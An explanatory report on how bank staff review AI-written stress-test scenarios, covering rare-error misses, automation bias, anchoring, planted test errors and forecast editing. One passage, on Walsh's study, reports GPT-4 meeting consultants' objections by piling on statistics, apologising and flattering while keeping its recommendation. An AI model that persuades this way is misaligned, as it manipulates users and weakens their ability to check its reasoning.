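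*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was present, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Scenario reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker.

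Part of the problem is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Haste also plays a part. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct an answer removes many of the misses. According to Chen and Howe, allowing corrections doesn't work in more difficult searches. Reviewing a scenario is probably closer to those searches.

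One kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A scenario reviewer who often sees weak explanations for inflation might similarly miss the one scenario that uses the wrong country's baseline.

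None of these experiments involved reading financial text. In most of them, people searched a picture for something they would recognise at once, whereas a scenario reviewer has to reason about whether a claim is wrong. The shift towards answering "nothing there" seems the most likely effect to carry over, because a reviewer who has approved 50 sound scenarios in a row may accept a doubtful figure in the next one.

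Better models could reduce the number of errors that get through but make review harder to sustain. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and reviewers catch only 50% of the errors because they now see so few. About 4 errors would get through, compared with 13 before. But reviewers would also catch only about 4 errors in 70 hours of reading, or one every 17 hours, compared with one every 2.4 hours before. Managers may then cut back on review, and the remaining reviewers will find it harder to stay alert.

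### A journal with too many submissions

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *More Versus Better* that submissions to the academic journal *Organization Science* were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. They attribute nearly all of the growth to AI-generated writing, based on scores from an AI detector, which is more reliable for trends than for single papers.

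The extra papers were mostly weak. Editors rejected 70% of the most heavily AI-written submissions without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. They invited revisions to 3% of the first group and 12% of the second.

This screening took a lot of extra work. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Gartenberg and colleagues, who edit the journal, write that "the humans are getting tired" and call the current system unsustainable.

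Reviewers had also begun to use AI, and more than 30% of recent reviews contained some AI writing. AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that the strain on reviewers may be part of the reason they use AI. An overloaded economist at a bank could likewise paste scenarios into a chatbot and sign off on its answer, and the bank's records would show a human review even though one had hardly taken place.

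In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, editor-in-chief Lamar Pierce argues for designing the evaluation of research from scratch instead of adjusting peer review. A bank can do something similar. Before running the model, it can work out how many scenarios its staff can review, because it decides how many to generate, whereas a journal can't control how many papers arrive.

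### Too many alerts

Letting software choose what people read saves time, but it can produce many false alarms. Banks already face this problem when they monitor payments for fraud and money laundering. If 100 of 100,000 payments are criminal, software that flags 90% of the criminal payments and only 2% of the honest ones produces 2,088 alerts, of which 90 are real. Investigators have to dismiss about 22 false alarms for every criminal payment they find. Because real alerts are so rare, investigators may dismiss one out of habit.

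An automatic check on scenarios is likely to have a better ratio of real to false alerts because errors are more common. If it flags 80% of the 42 faulty scenarios and 20% of the 798 sound ones, it produces 193 alerts, of which 34 are real. Reading the flagged scenarios takes 16 hours, compared with 70 for the full set. However, the software misses 8 errors and a reviewer with a 70% detection rate misses another 10, so about 18 get through, compared with 13 if the reviewer reads everything.

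In Soleimani's results, the check that compares levels with stated changes would have flagged about 666 of Llama's 744 accepted scenarios and none of GPT's. Reading the Llama alerts would take 55 hours, and nearly all would show the same weakness in arithmetic. When alerts are that common, the bank should fix or replace the generator rather than send them all to a reviewer.

### What each remedy gives up

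The table compares ways to reduce the load or check how well reviewers cope with it. The times assume five minutes per scenario.

| Remedy | Reading time | What the bank gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One scenario per template | 2.5 hours | Most errors that affect only one scenario |
| The 30 scenarios with the largest losses | 2.5 hours | Errors that make a scenario too mild |
| One background setting instead of four | 17.5 hours | Some variety in the stories |
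| Automatic triage, as assumed above | 16 hours | Errors that the software doesn't flag |
| 20 planted errors | 1.7 hours extra | Staff time to write, track and remove them |

Reading the largest losses first is a common-sense form of risk-based sampling, but the worst scenarios may all come from one template, as GPT's did. This method is also better at catching errors that exaggerate a loss than errors that understate one. An understated loss moves the scenario down the list, where nobody reads it, yet this kind of error is the most likely to leave a bank with too little capital. A better sample would also include some scenarios with surprisingly small losses.

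Reviewing fewer scenarios may be the best remedy, provided the bank discards the rest. In the same 70 hours, a reviewer could read 280 scenarios for 15 minutes each. If the extra time raises the detection rate to 90%, one or two errors remain in the 280, compared with 13 in all 840. The bank would lose two thirds of its scenarios but perhaps not much variety. Since the background material barely affected GPT's losses, one setting, with 210 scenarios, might serve almost as well as four.

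### Planting errors to test reviewers

This arithmetic requires a detection rate. A bank can measure its own by planting known errors among real scenarios. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require airports to use a similar system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The system tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one, and in the US, screeners who fall below a monthly standard need further training. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest using planted mammograms to audit radiologists.

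A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. For the 42 errors in the example, the reviewer would then miss between 6 and 22. The bank can narrow the range by combining results over several months or across reviewers. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches every misplaced minus sign may still overlook a missing link between a port closure and food prices.

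Planting errors may also help people find real ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for letters, and planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students got no better at finding a type of target that the researchers never planted. A bank that plants only arithmetic errors should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at judging economics.

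Planted errors are not a reliable substitute for a second reviewer. Chen and Howe compared having two people check every image with having one person check images that included many planted targets. With planting, people found more real targets but also reported more that weren't there, and their ability to tell the difference did not convincingly improve. In the first of the two experiments, they also took longer to decide that an image contained no target, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, perhaps because their targets were letters that were easy to identify once seen. Scenarios are more ambiguous, so reviewers who expect planted errors might start rejecting sound but unusual ones.

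Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, but not where. The bank also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before approval. Evans and colleagues took a similar precaution by blocking their planted mammograms from the hospital's official results.

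## Why reviewers accept wrong AI output

By planting errors, a bank can learn how many its reviewers miss, but not why they miss them. Reviewers miss some because they have many scenarios to read and errors are rare. But a reviewer with plenty of time and only one scenario can still approve a bad one, because a finished draft influences the reviewer's judgment. The bank needs to know how the draft does this, since a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Most of the evidence comes from research on puzzles, school marking and auditing. Many of those tasks have a correct answer, which a recession scenario usually lacks.

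### Following a wrong output and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake. They follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises this distinction from earlier research on people.

Suppose a reviewer of the port-strike scenario has just read a new forecast that puts baseline growth at 0.5% instead of 1.5%. Approving the draft with the old baseline would be an error of commission, because the reviewer had evidence against it. If the automatic screening reported no problems and the reviewer then never asked what happens to food prices when the ports close, that would be an error of omission.

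*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In the first experiment, 359 people solved reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

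That 80% is probably too high for an economist reviewing a scenario, because the economist has relevant training and more at stake. But anyone who doubted the chatbot could work out the right answer, and an economist can't work out the right depth for a hypothetical recession.

Better AI may also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Similarly, a bank economist using GPT-5.6-luna, whose subtraction was always correct in Soleimani's test, may find no arithmetic errors in the first 20 scenarios and stop checking whether the recessions are deep enough.

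### Staying close to the draft's numbers

A reviewer can reject the model's number and still let it influence the replacement. Suppose an economist would have chosen a growth shock of −6 points without seeing a draft. The model's draft has −4, which the economist considers too mild and changes to −5. The edit log records a correction, so the review appears to have worked, but the shock is still a point smaller than the economist's unaided judgement. A simple formula describes this anchoring:

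approved shock = own estimate + w × (draft − own estimate)

The weight w is 0 if the draft has no influence and 1 if the reviewer accepts it unchanged. In this example it is 0.5.

Giving the draft some weight can be reasonable, because it may include something that the economist forgot. A bank has no correct answer to compare against, so it can't tell from one scenario whether this weight, w, is too high. But it can measure how much an arbitrary number influences its reviewers by giving half of them a draft with a shock of −3 and the other half the same draft with −6. If the first group approves −4.0 on average and the second −5.5, the 3-point difference between the drafts has produced a 1.5-point difference between the approved shocks, so w is 0.5.

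### Mistaking good writing for good reasoning

Language models write fluently even when their reasoning is poor. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that organisations may adopt well-written policy proposals that rest on weak evidence about cause and effect. This warning is based on argument rather than measurement, but it applies directly to scenarios, which consist largely of causal claims. In the port-strike narrative, "the central bank raises rates to 4.5% to contain imported inflation" sounds sensible but doesn't explain why the central bank stops at 4.5%.

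Asking the model to explain its output may not help reviewers catch errors. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the employees questioned a recommendation, the model typically added statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, then offered a wider range of arguments.

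Business analysis of this kind is fairly similar to scenario review, since both involve judging a reasoned case with numbers. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and Walsh's article describes the model's tactics but doesn't report how often they changed a consultant's mind. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is still sensible. For example, a reviewer who doubts the 4.5% should look up what central banks did in earlier supply shocks.

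Errors in polished work can reach the client, as they did in a report that Deloitte Australia delivered to the Australian government. Taxpayers paid A$440,000 for the report, according to Thorbecke (2025) in *AI Slop Is Coming for the Workplace*. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* says that it cited studies that didn't exist and misquoted a judge. An outside expert in welfare law noticed the errors. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work, while the government said that the main substance of the review still stood. A reviewer could check an invented precedent in a financial scenario just as easily by looking it up, but an implausible link between two economic variables has no citation to check.

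### Relying on the next person

The port-strike file passes through automatic screening, an economist, an independent challenger and a committee. Each human reviewer may work less carefully because the file also gets other checks.

*The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* reports an experiment in which accounting students stood in for inexperienced auditors. The students did significantly worse when they divided the work with a colleague than when they divided it with a technological tool or worked alone, apparently because they were less engaged. They shared a task rather than checking each other's work, so the result applies only loosely to a challenger, but it suggests that adding a colleague may reduce effort more than adding software does.

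Extra reviewers can still help even if each one relaxes. If a single reviewer catches 70% of errors, 30% get through. If three people work independently and each catches only 50%, 12.5% get through. The extra reviewers would add nothing only if each person's detection rate fell to about 33%. Giving each person a different task, as the eight-stage procedure does, should limit the drop in detection rates.

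### Checking values from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task that resembles the clerical part of scenario review. They showed 2,784 US online workers ten tables from corporate reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to accept it or mark it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

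They varied three things at random and measured the effects on the last seven tables:

- **Early quality.** The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven.
- **The burden of correcting.** Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They rejected fewer values, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values by mistake.
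- **Incentives.** Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus didn't improve accuracy.

Requiring people to type in corrections didn't make them less accurate overall, although the paper's abstract presents the second result as a warning. They handled 68% of the values correctly with this requirement and 66% without it. That small advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

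For a bank, the balance between the two kinds of mistake may matter more than overall accuracy. An economist can approve the port-strike draft with one click, but objecting to a number in it means choosing a new one, giving a reason, updating every related figure and sending the scenario back through screening. Good record-keeping can therefore discourage objections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones the first rejects. They didn't test this, and it requires more staff, but a bank could at least let reviewers flag a doubtful figure without replacing it.

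Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values.

Scepticism helps much less when errors are rare, so the experiment does not show that a bank should pick its most sceptical staff. Four of the last seven values were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of sound items, while a more trusting reviewer catches 60% and wrongly rejects 15%. With the experiment's mix of values, the sceptic is more accurate, at 75% compared with 71%. Among 840 scenarios of which 42 are faulty, the sceptic catches about six more faulty ones but rejects about 80 more sound ones. A bank might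 accept that trade-off if a missed error is very costly, but it would lose many of the unusual scenarios it wanted.

The type of error made the largest difference:

| Error in the suggested value | Share corrected | Similar error in a scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong digits | 82% | Inflation of 6% entered as 9% |
| Right number from the wrong row or column | About 77% | Baseline taken from the wrong year |
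| Number that doesn't meet the stated definition | 31% | Interest-rate level entered as a shock |

Participants had the definitions on the screen and still missed most errors that required understanding them. On another table, only 21% recognised that the suggested value was correct, which required specialist knowledge. These results come from a few tables and from people without relevant training, so economists would probably do better. Misapplied concepts still seem likely to be harder to catch than misplaced digits, which are visible.

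The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors people would have avoided by extracting the values themselves.

### The same wrong mark from a person or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolates the effect of believing that a machine produced the output. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A random half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the others read that an AI had. The mark was always wrong by three points, either too harsh (the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8) or too lenient (the student had one right and deserved 2).

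The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were, on average, from the deserved mark:

| Suggested mark | Deserved mark | Remaining error, colleague's mark | Remaining error, AI's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh marks, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers such as age and experience. The margin of error runs from roughly 8% to 36%. The unadjusted gap in the table is about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

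Most of the teachers' error occurred even without the AI label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark of 5 still ended up 1.38 points from the correct mark, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so working out the mark required almost no judgement. Anchoring on the 5 probably explains much of the remaining error, but the experiment can't show how much because every teacher saw a suggested mark.

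In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou offers an explanation for the difference between harsh and lenient marks: when the AI is strict, "people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers rated the grader only after they had given their own marks. The paper also describes the ratings inconsistently: it reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, but elsewhere attributes the effect on harsh marks to a higher rating of the AI's ability.

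The direction of an error matters even more in a stress test. A scenario that is too severe makes a bank hold more capital than it needs, which is expensive, while one that is too mild may leave it short of capital in a real crisis. If bank reviewers also see severity as a sign of competence, they will be slower to soften an overly severe scenario from an AI than one from a colleague.

When marks were too lenient, teachers corrected them about equally whether they were labelled as AI or human, but under both labels they left more of the error in place than they did with harsh marks. Bank reviewers also have an incentive that the teachers lacked, because a milder scenario usually means a lower capital requirement. They might therefore question severe scenarios more than mild ones, whether AI or a person wrote them.

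In another set of experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people without medical training followed an AI in a simulated medical task equally often whether it tended to raise false alarms or to miss cases. A bank could test whether the direction of an error matters to its own staff by giving them one scenario that is too severe and one that is too mild, each labelled at random as the work of a colleague or a model.

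Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most clearly to harsh AI marks. The differences between some of these groups were uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing reviewers, but they suggest that people familiar with technology don't necessarily check carefully.

### Auditors who inherit someone else's test

Some of the closest professional evidence comes from auditing. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment by Xiaoxing Li, Anna Gold, Joseph Brazel and Justin Leiby, published in 2025, with 173 audit practitioners. All saw a data analysis in which a company's sales looked normal except for one inconsistency that could indicate fraud. Among those told they had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said it needed more work and took the matter to their supervisor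 or the company's management. Only 26% of those who had inherited the analysis did so, rising to 34% when it came with a memo explaining how the other person had developed it.

The tool was a data test rather than a language model, and it displayed the warning sign. But a similar situation arises in scenario review, where an economist often uses a prompt template that a former colleague wrote. If the template puts every recession 3 to 5 points below the baseline, the economist may treat that range as settled.

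The 28-point gap between people who developed an analysis and people who inherited one is too large to dismiss as chance. The memo's benefit is less certain, because the 8-point improvement represents only four or five people if the three groups were about equal in size.

Reviewers might be more alert if they helped write the template, but they would also lose their independence. A bank can get part of the benefit by having the economist who edits the scenarios help write the template and by giving the challenger a memo.

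### When experts trust AI too little

People often give a machine's advice too little weight rather than too much, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than people overall.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and some saw an AI's grades and the reasons for them. Those who saw the grades chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when the grades clearly favoured one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

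The participants also followed an AI that the researchers had called potentially discriminatory just as often as one designed to be fair, so distrust didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. The task resembles a credit decision more than a stress test, but the participants included bankers and had real money at stake.

Auditors can also ignore good advice. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. According to Illinois CPA Society (2026), the auditors assessed a discount rate, which converts future income into a present value. A valuation specialist always pointed out that the rate proposed by the client's management was aggressive, but the researchers varied how heavily the specialist relied on AI. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill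 gave far less weight to the advice when it relied more on AI. The reduction was smaller among those who had written about their strongest skill.

Judging a discount rate is the closest of these tasks to scenario review, because it requires an opinion about an uncertain financial number. It also shows that rejecting AI output isn't always the cautious choice. An economist who dismisses model output that indicates a risk of a liquidity crisis may leave the bank with a scenario that is too mild.

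In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own, although both drew on overlapping information. An economist can make the same mistake after reading the news articles that were in the model's prompt. If the economist and the model then both predict a deep recession, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Information that the AI didn't have did improve the radiologists' performance. In scenario review, such information might be the bank's unpublished plan to sell its shipping loans.

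Automation bias may also be weaker among experts than laboratory studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers who were paid little and had little reason to check carefully. A bank shouldn't assume that its economists will behave like those workers, although thirteen studies can't settle the matter and the Greek teachers are a counterexample, since they were experts doing a familiar task.

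### What helps reviewers judge better

Some remedies try to make reviewers trust AI less, which can lead them to reject correct output. Better remedies help them tell good output from bad.

Telling people how reliable the AI is can make them less likely to accept its errors. In an experiment on detecting lies, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) found that people with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have done alone, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. General warnings about AI errors also reduced the influence of a biased AI in the simulated medical task. A warning takes almost no effort, but a bank can state a model's accuracy only where it can measure it. It could tell reviewers that 90% of Llama's scenarios contained a mismatch between levels and stated changes, but it has no comparable figure for whether a recession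 is too mild.

| Countermeasure | Measured effect | Cost | Difficulty in scenario review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own estimate before seeing the AI's | Less over-reliance (*Trusting the Tool*) | Perhaps 10 extra minutes per scenario | The estimate may itself be poor |
| Payment plus feedback after each answer | Rejection of wrong answers rose from 20% to 42% (Shaw and Nave) | $0.20 per correct answer and a $20 lottery | Feedback requires a known answer |
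| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | No improvement (Beck and colleagues) | £0.75 per winner | Nobody can score most judgements |
| Memo on how a colleague built the test | Follow-up rose from 26% to 34%, possibly by chance (AlphaGalileo) | A few hours per template | The memo may make a poor template look sound |
| Telling people the AI's accuracy | Performance recovered to people's own level (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Very little | Accuracy on severity is unknown |

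The costs in staff time are rough estimates, and the effects aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

Feedback combined with payment has the largest measured effect on resisting wrong answers. Shaw and Nave told 238 people immediately whether each answer was right and paid them for correct ones. These people rejected more wrong advice and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they became more discriminating as well as more suspicious. They still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the one puzzle they did without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of payment. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus alone, so feedback may have mattered more, but the two studies used quite different tasks and payments.

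A bank can give this kind of feedback on planted errors. If a reviewer approves a planted scenario with the interest-rate level entered as the shock, the software can flag the mistake immediately. It can also flag when a reviewer rejects a sound calculation. It can't do this for disputes about whether a five-month port closure is plausible.

Explanations are less reliable. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. For example, the line "−2.5 − 1.5 = −4.0" lets a reviewer verify the growth shock in seconds. A paragraph on why the central bank would stop at 4.5% gives the reviewer more to read and perhaps more reason to agree. A bank should therefore ask the model for calculations, dates and sources that a person can check, and treat further argument with caution.

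Giving reviewers more time does not reliably help either. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72% of the time with a 30-second limit and 75% without one. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but rejected more correct values. Extra time is probably most useful when reviewers use it for a specific task, such as writing down an estimate before opening the draft.

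Training is popular, but its effect on whether reviewers accept wrong AI output is largely unmeasured. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The team that ran the teacher experiment is developing a training programme of this kind. A useful exercise for scenario reviewers might show them their own value of w from the anchoring test.

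There is also little direct evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the interface, but it gives no estimate of how much a named, responsible reviewer would help. Naming one is easy, but if a bank holds reviewers responsible only for the errors they miss, they can protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual. The bank should also count the sound scenarios they reject, which requires planting some unusual but carefully checked scenarios among the faulty ones.

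## Whether human editing improves quality

An editor who spots a wrong number has to replace it with a better one, but "better" is hard to define for an event that may never happen. Without a definition, a bank can't tell whether its edits improved the scenario, even if it knows how many it made.

### What makes one scenario better than another

A good scenario is consistent with itself, plausible, severe enough to test the bank, relevant to what the bank owns, and different from the scenarios it already has. An edit can improve or damage any of these qualities:

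| Quality | Edit that would help the port-strike scenario | Edit that would harm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Correct the stated change in the interest rate | Raise inflation and leave the related figures alone |
| Plausibility | Explain why the strike lasts five months | Add an unrelated earthquake to increase the losses |
| Severity | Deepen a recession that is too shallow for a five-month closure | Soften the recession to match the last one |
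| Relevance | Add the effect on the bank's shipping loans | Move the damage to farming, where the bank has no loans |
| Difference | Change the cause if the library already has two strikes | Turn an unusual story into an ordinary recession |

Consistency is the easiest to check, but an editor who checks only the subtraction can miss numbers that refer to different periods. Soleimani's scenarios describe the last quarter of 2027, while the growth and inflation baselines are figures for the whole year and the interest-rate baseline is the rate in August 2026. Soleimani calls this mismatch the most serious unresolved specification issue in the paper and estimates that it could misstate the interest-rate shock by about one percentage point.

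Some of the qualities conflict. A seven-point drop in growth tests a bank harder than a four-point drop, but fewer economists will find it plausible. A bank should decide which quality matters most for a given scenario before anyone edits it. Otherwise an editor who makes the scenario more plausible can also make it less useful.

### What can stand in for accuracy

Most severe scenarios never happen, so banks usually can't check them against outcomes, as a company can with a forecast of next month's sales. Even if a port did close as a scenario described, that would be only one case, and the government might respond differently than the scenario assumed. Banks therefore need other measures of a scenario's quality, and each has a weakness.

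Experts' ratings of a scenario may hide its faults. In *Development and content validity of an AI-assisted simulation scenario for orthotic fabrication*, six specialists judged a training scenario for occupational therapists that researchers had developed with ChatGPT. Every specialist gave every component one of the top two marks on a four-point scale, which produced a perfect validity score. But their written comments asked for changes to the materials, the safety warnings and the clinical realism. A bank that collects only scores from its reviewers could therefore conclude that a scenario needs no editing when the reviewers would have asked for changes.

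Another substitute is to write scenarios for a past date and compare them with what happened, as Soleimani suggests. Hindsight makes this difficult, because a model trained on thousands of articles about the 2008 crisis can't write as if it were 2007, and neither can an economist who worked through the crisis. Recent dates reduce the problem for the model if its training data ends before them, but the human editor still knows what happened.

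A bank can also count how many of its known weak points a set of scenarios covers. Soleimani's GPT scenarios each named about four vulnerable sectors, most often banks, commercial real estate and construction. The bank could compare these sectors with its largest loans, but it would first have to standardise the names because the model used 409 different sector labels. This count doesn't measure whether the scenarios cover weak points the bank hasn't yet discovered, and finding those is part of the reason for running a stress test.

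### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published the obvious test of whether human editing improves AI-written financial scenarios. In that test, experts would edit some scenarios and leave others alone, and people who don't know which were edited would then rate them all.

The closest evidence comes from medical training. *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?* reports higher quality scores for ChatGPT-4's emergency scenarios after people gave feedback and the model revised them. It was a small feasibility study with too few cases for a firm comparison. The scenarios were meant to prepare medical teams for an emergency, so the raters used quite different criteria from those needed to judge whether a growth shock is plausible.

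*Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* describes a larger, randomised trial in which 67 medical students worked through a case written by GPT-5 and 64 worked through one written by a clinician. Experts reviewed the GPT-5 case and asked the model for changes, but they were not allowed to rewrite it by hand. No students saw the unreviewed version, so the trial can't show whether the review improved the case.

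### What happened when people adjusted sales forecasts

Companies have edited computer output for decades and eventually learn whether the edits helped. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Statistical software produced each forecast, and staff could then change it. They changed 75% on average, and 91% at the food company.

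At the companies other than the retailer, forecasters' changes reduced the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 percentage points. Some edits were very good, but many were bad. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Reducing a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as when the software predicted 600 sales, a forecaster raised the figure to 650, and the company sold 580. If the companies had banned increases and kept the reductions, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

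Fildes and Goodwin attribute the effect of a change's size to the courage it takes to make a large one. A forecaster who doubles a number and is wrong has to answer to senior managers, so most do it only when they have good information, such as news of a coming promotion. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes to show that they were still doing their job. Upward changes did badly because forecasters were too optimistic about sales, encouraged by colleagues in marketing.

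*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the journal article on this research, also reports that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies, but that smaller adjustments often reduced accuracy.

When forecasters at the fourth company, the retailer, raised a forecast, the average error more than doubled, from 32% to 65%. This may not mean they judged demand badly, because Fildes and Goodwin found that they were often deciding how much stock to hold rather than predicting sales. They entered a level of demand that sales would seldom exceed. If the software predicted 500 units, they might enter 550 to avoid running out.

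Editors can make a stress scenario too mild. A stress test needs a severe outcome, but an economist who is used to forecasting may soften the numbers toward what would most likely happen. The instructions to the editor should therefore state whether a number is meant to be typical of such an event or unusually bad.

The optimistic bias that leads people to raise sales forecasts may also lead them to make the recession in a scenario milder, which a bank's managers have reasons to welcome. Nobody has tested this, and some editors may instead make the recession more severe to look prudent.

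The finding about the size of edits is less likely to hold for scenarios. Large changes worked for sales because forecasters expected to be found out if they were wrong. An economist who cuts a seven-point recession to five points will probably never be proved wrong, so a large edit to a scenario takes less courage and is weaker evidence of good information. Having to write down a reason can replace some of that pressure. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

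### Whether people and AI do better together

Sales forecasting software is simpler than a language model, so research on people working with AI may be a better guide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. If scenario ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.2 means an average rating 2 points lower.

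On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, adding human judgment made the results more accurate than the AI alone in one task and less accurate in another. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

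A bank could decide separately for each part of a scenario whether a person should edit the model's output. An economist probably knows more than the model about the bank's customers, so editing that part should help. Software is better at subtraction, so a person who overrules it there will usually make the result worse. The severity of a hypothetical recession is a harder case, because nobody knows whether the economist's estimate or the model's is better.

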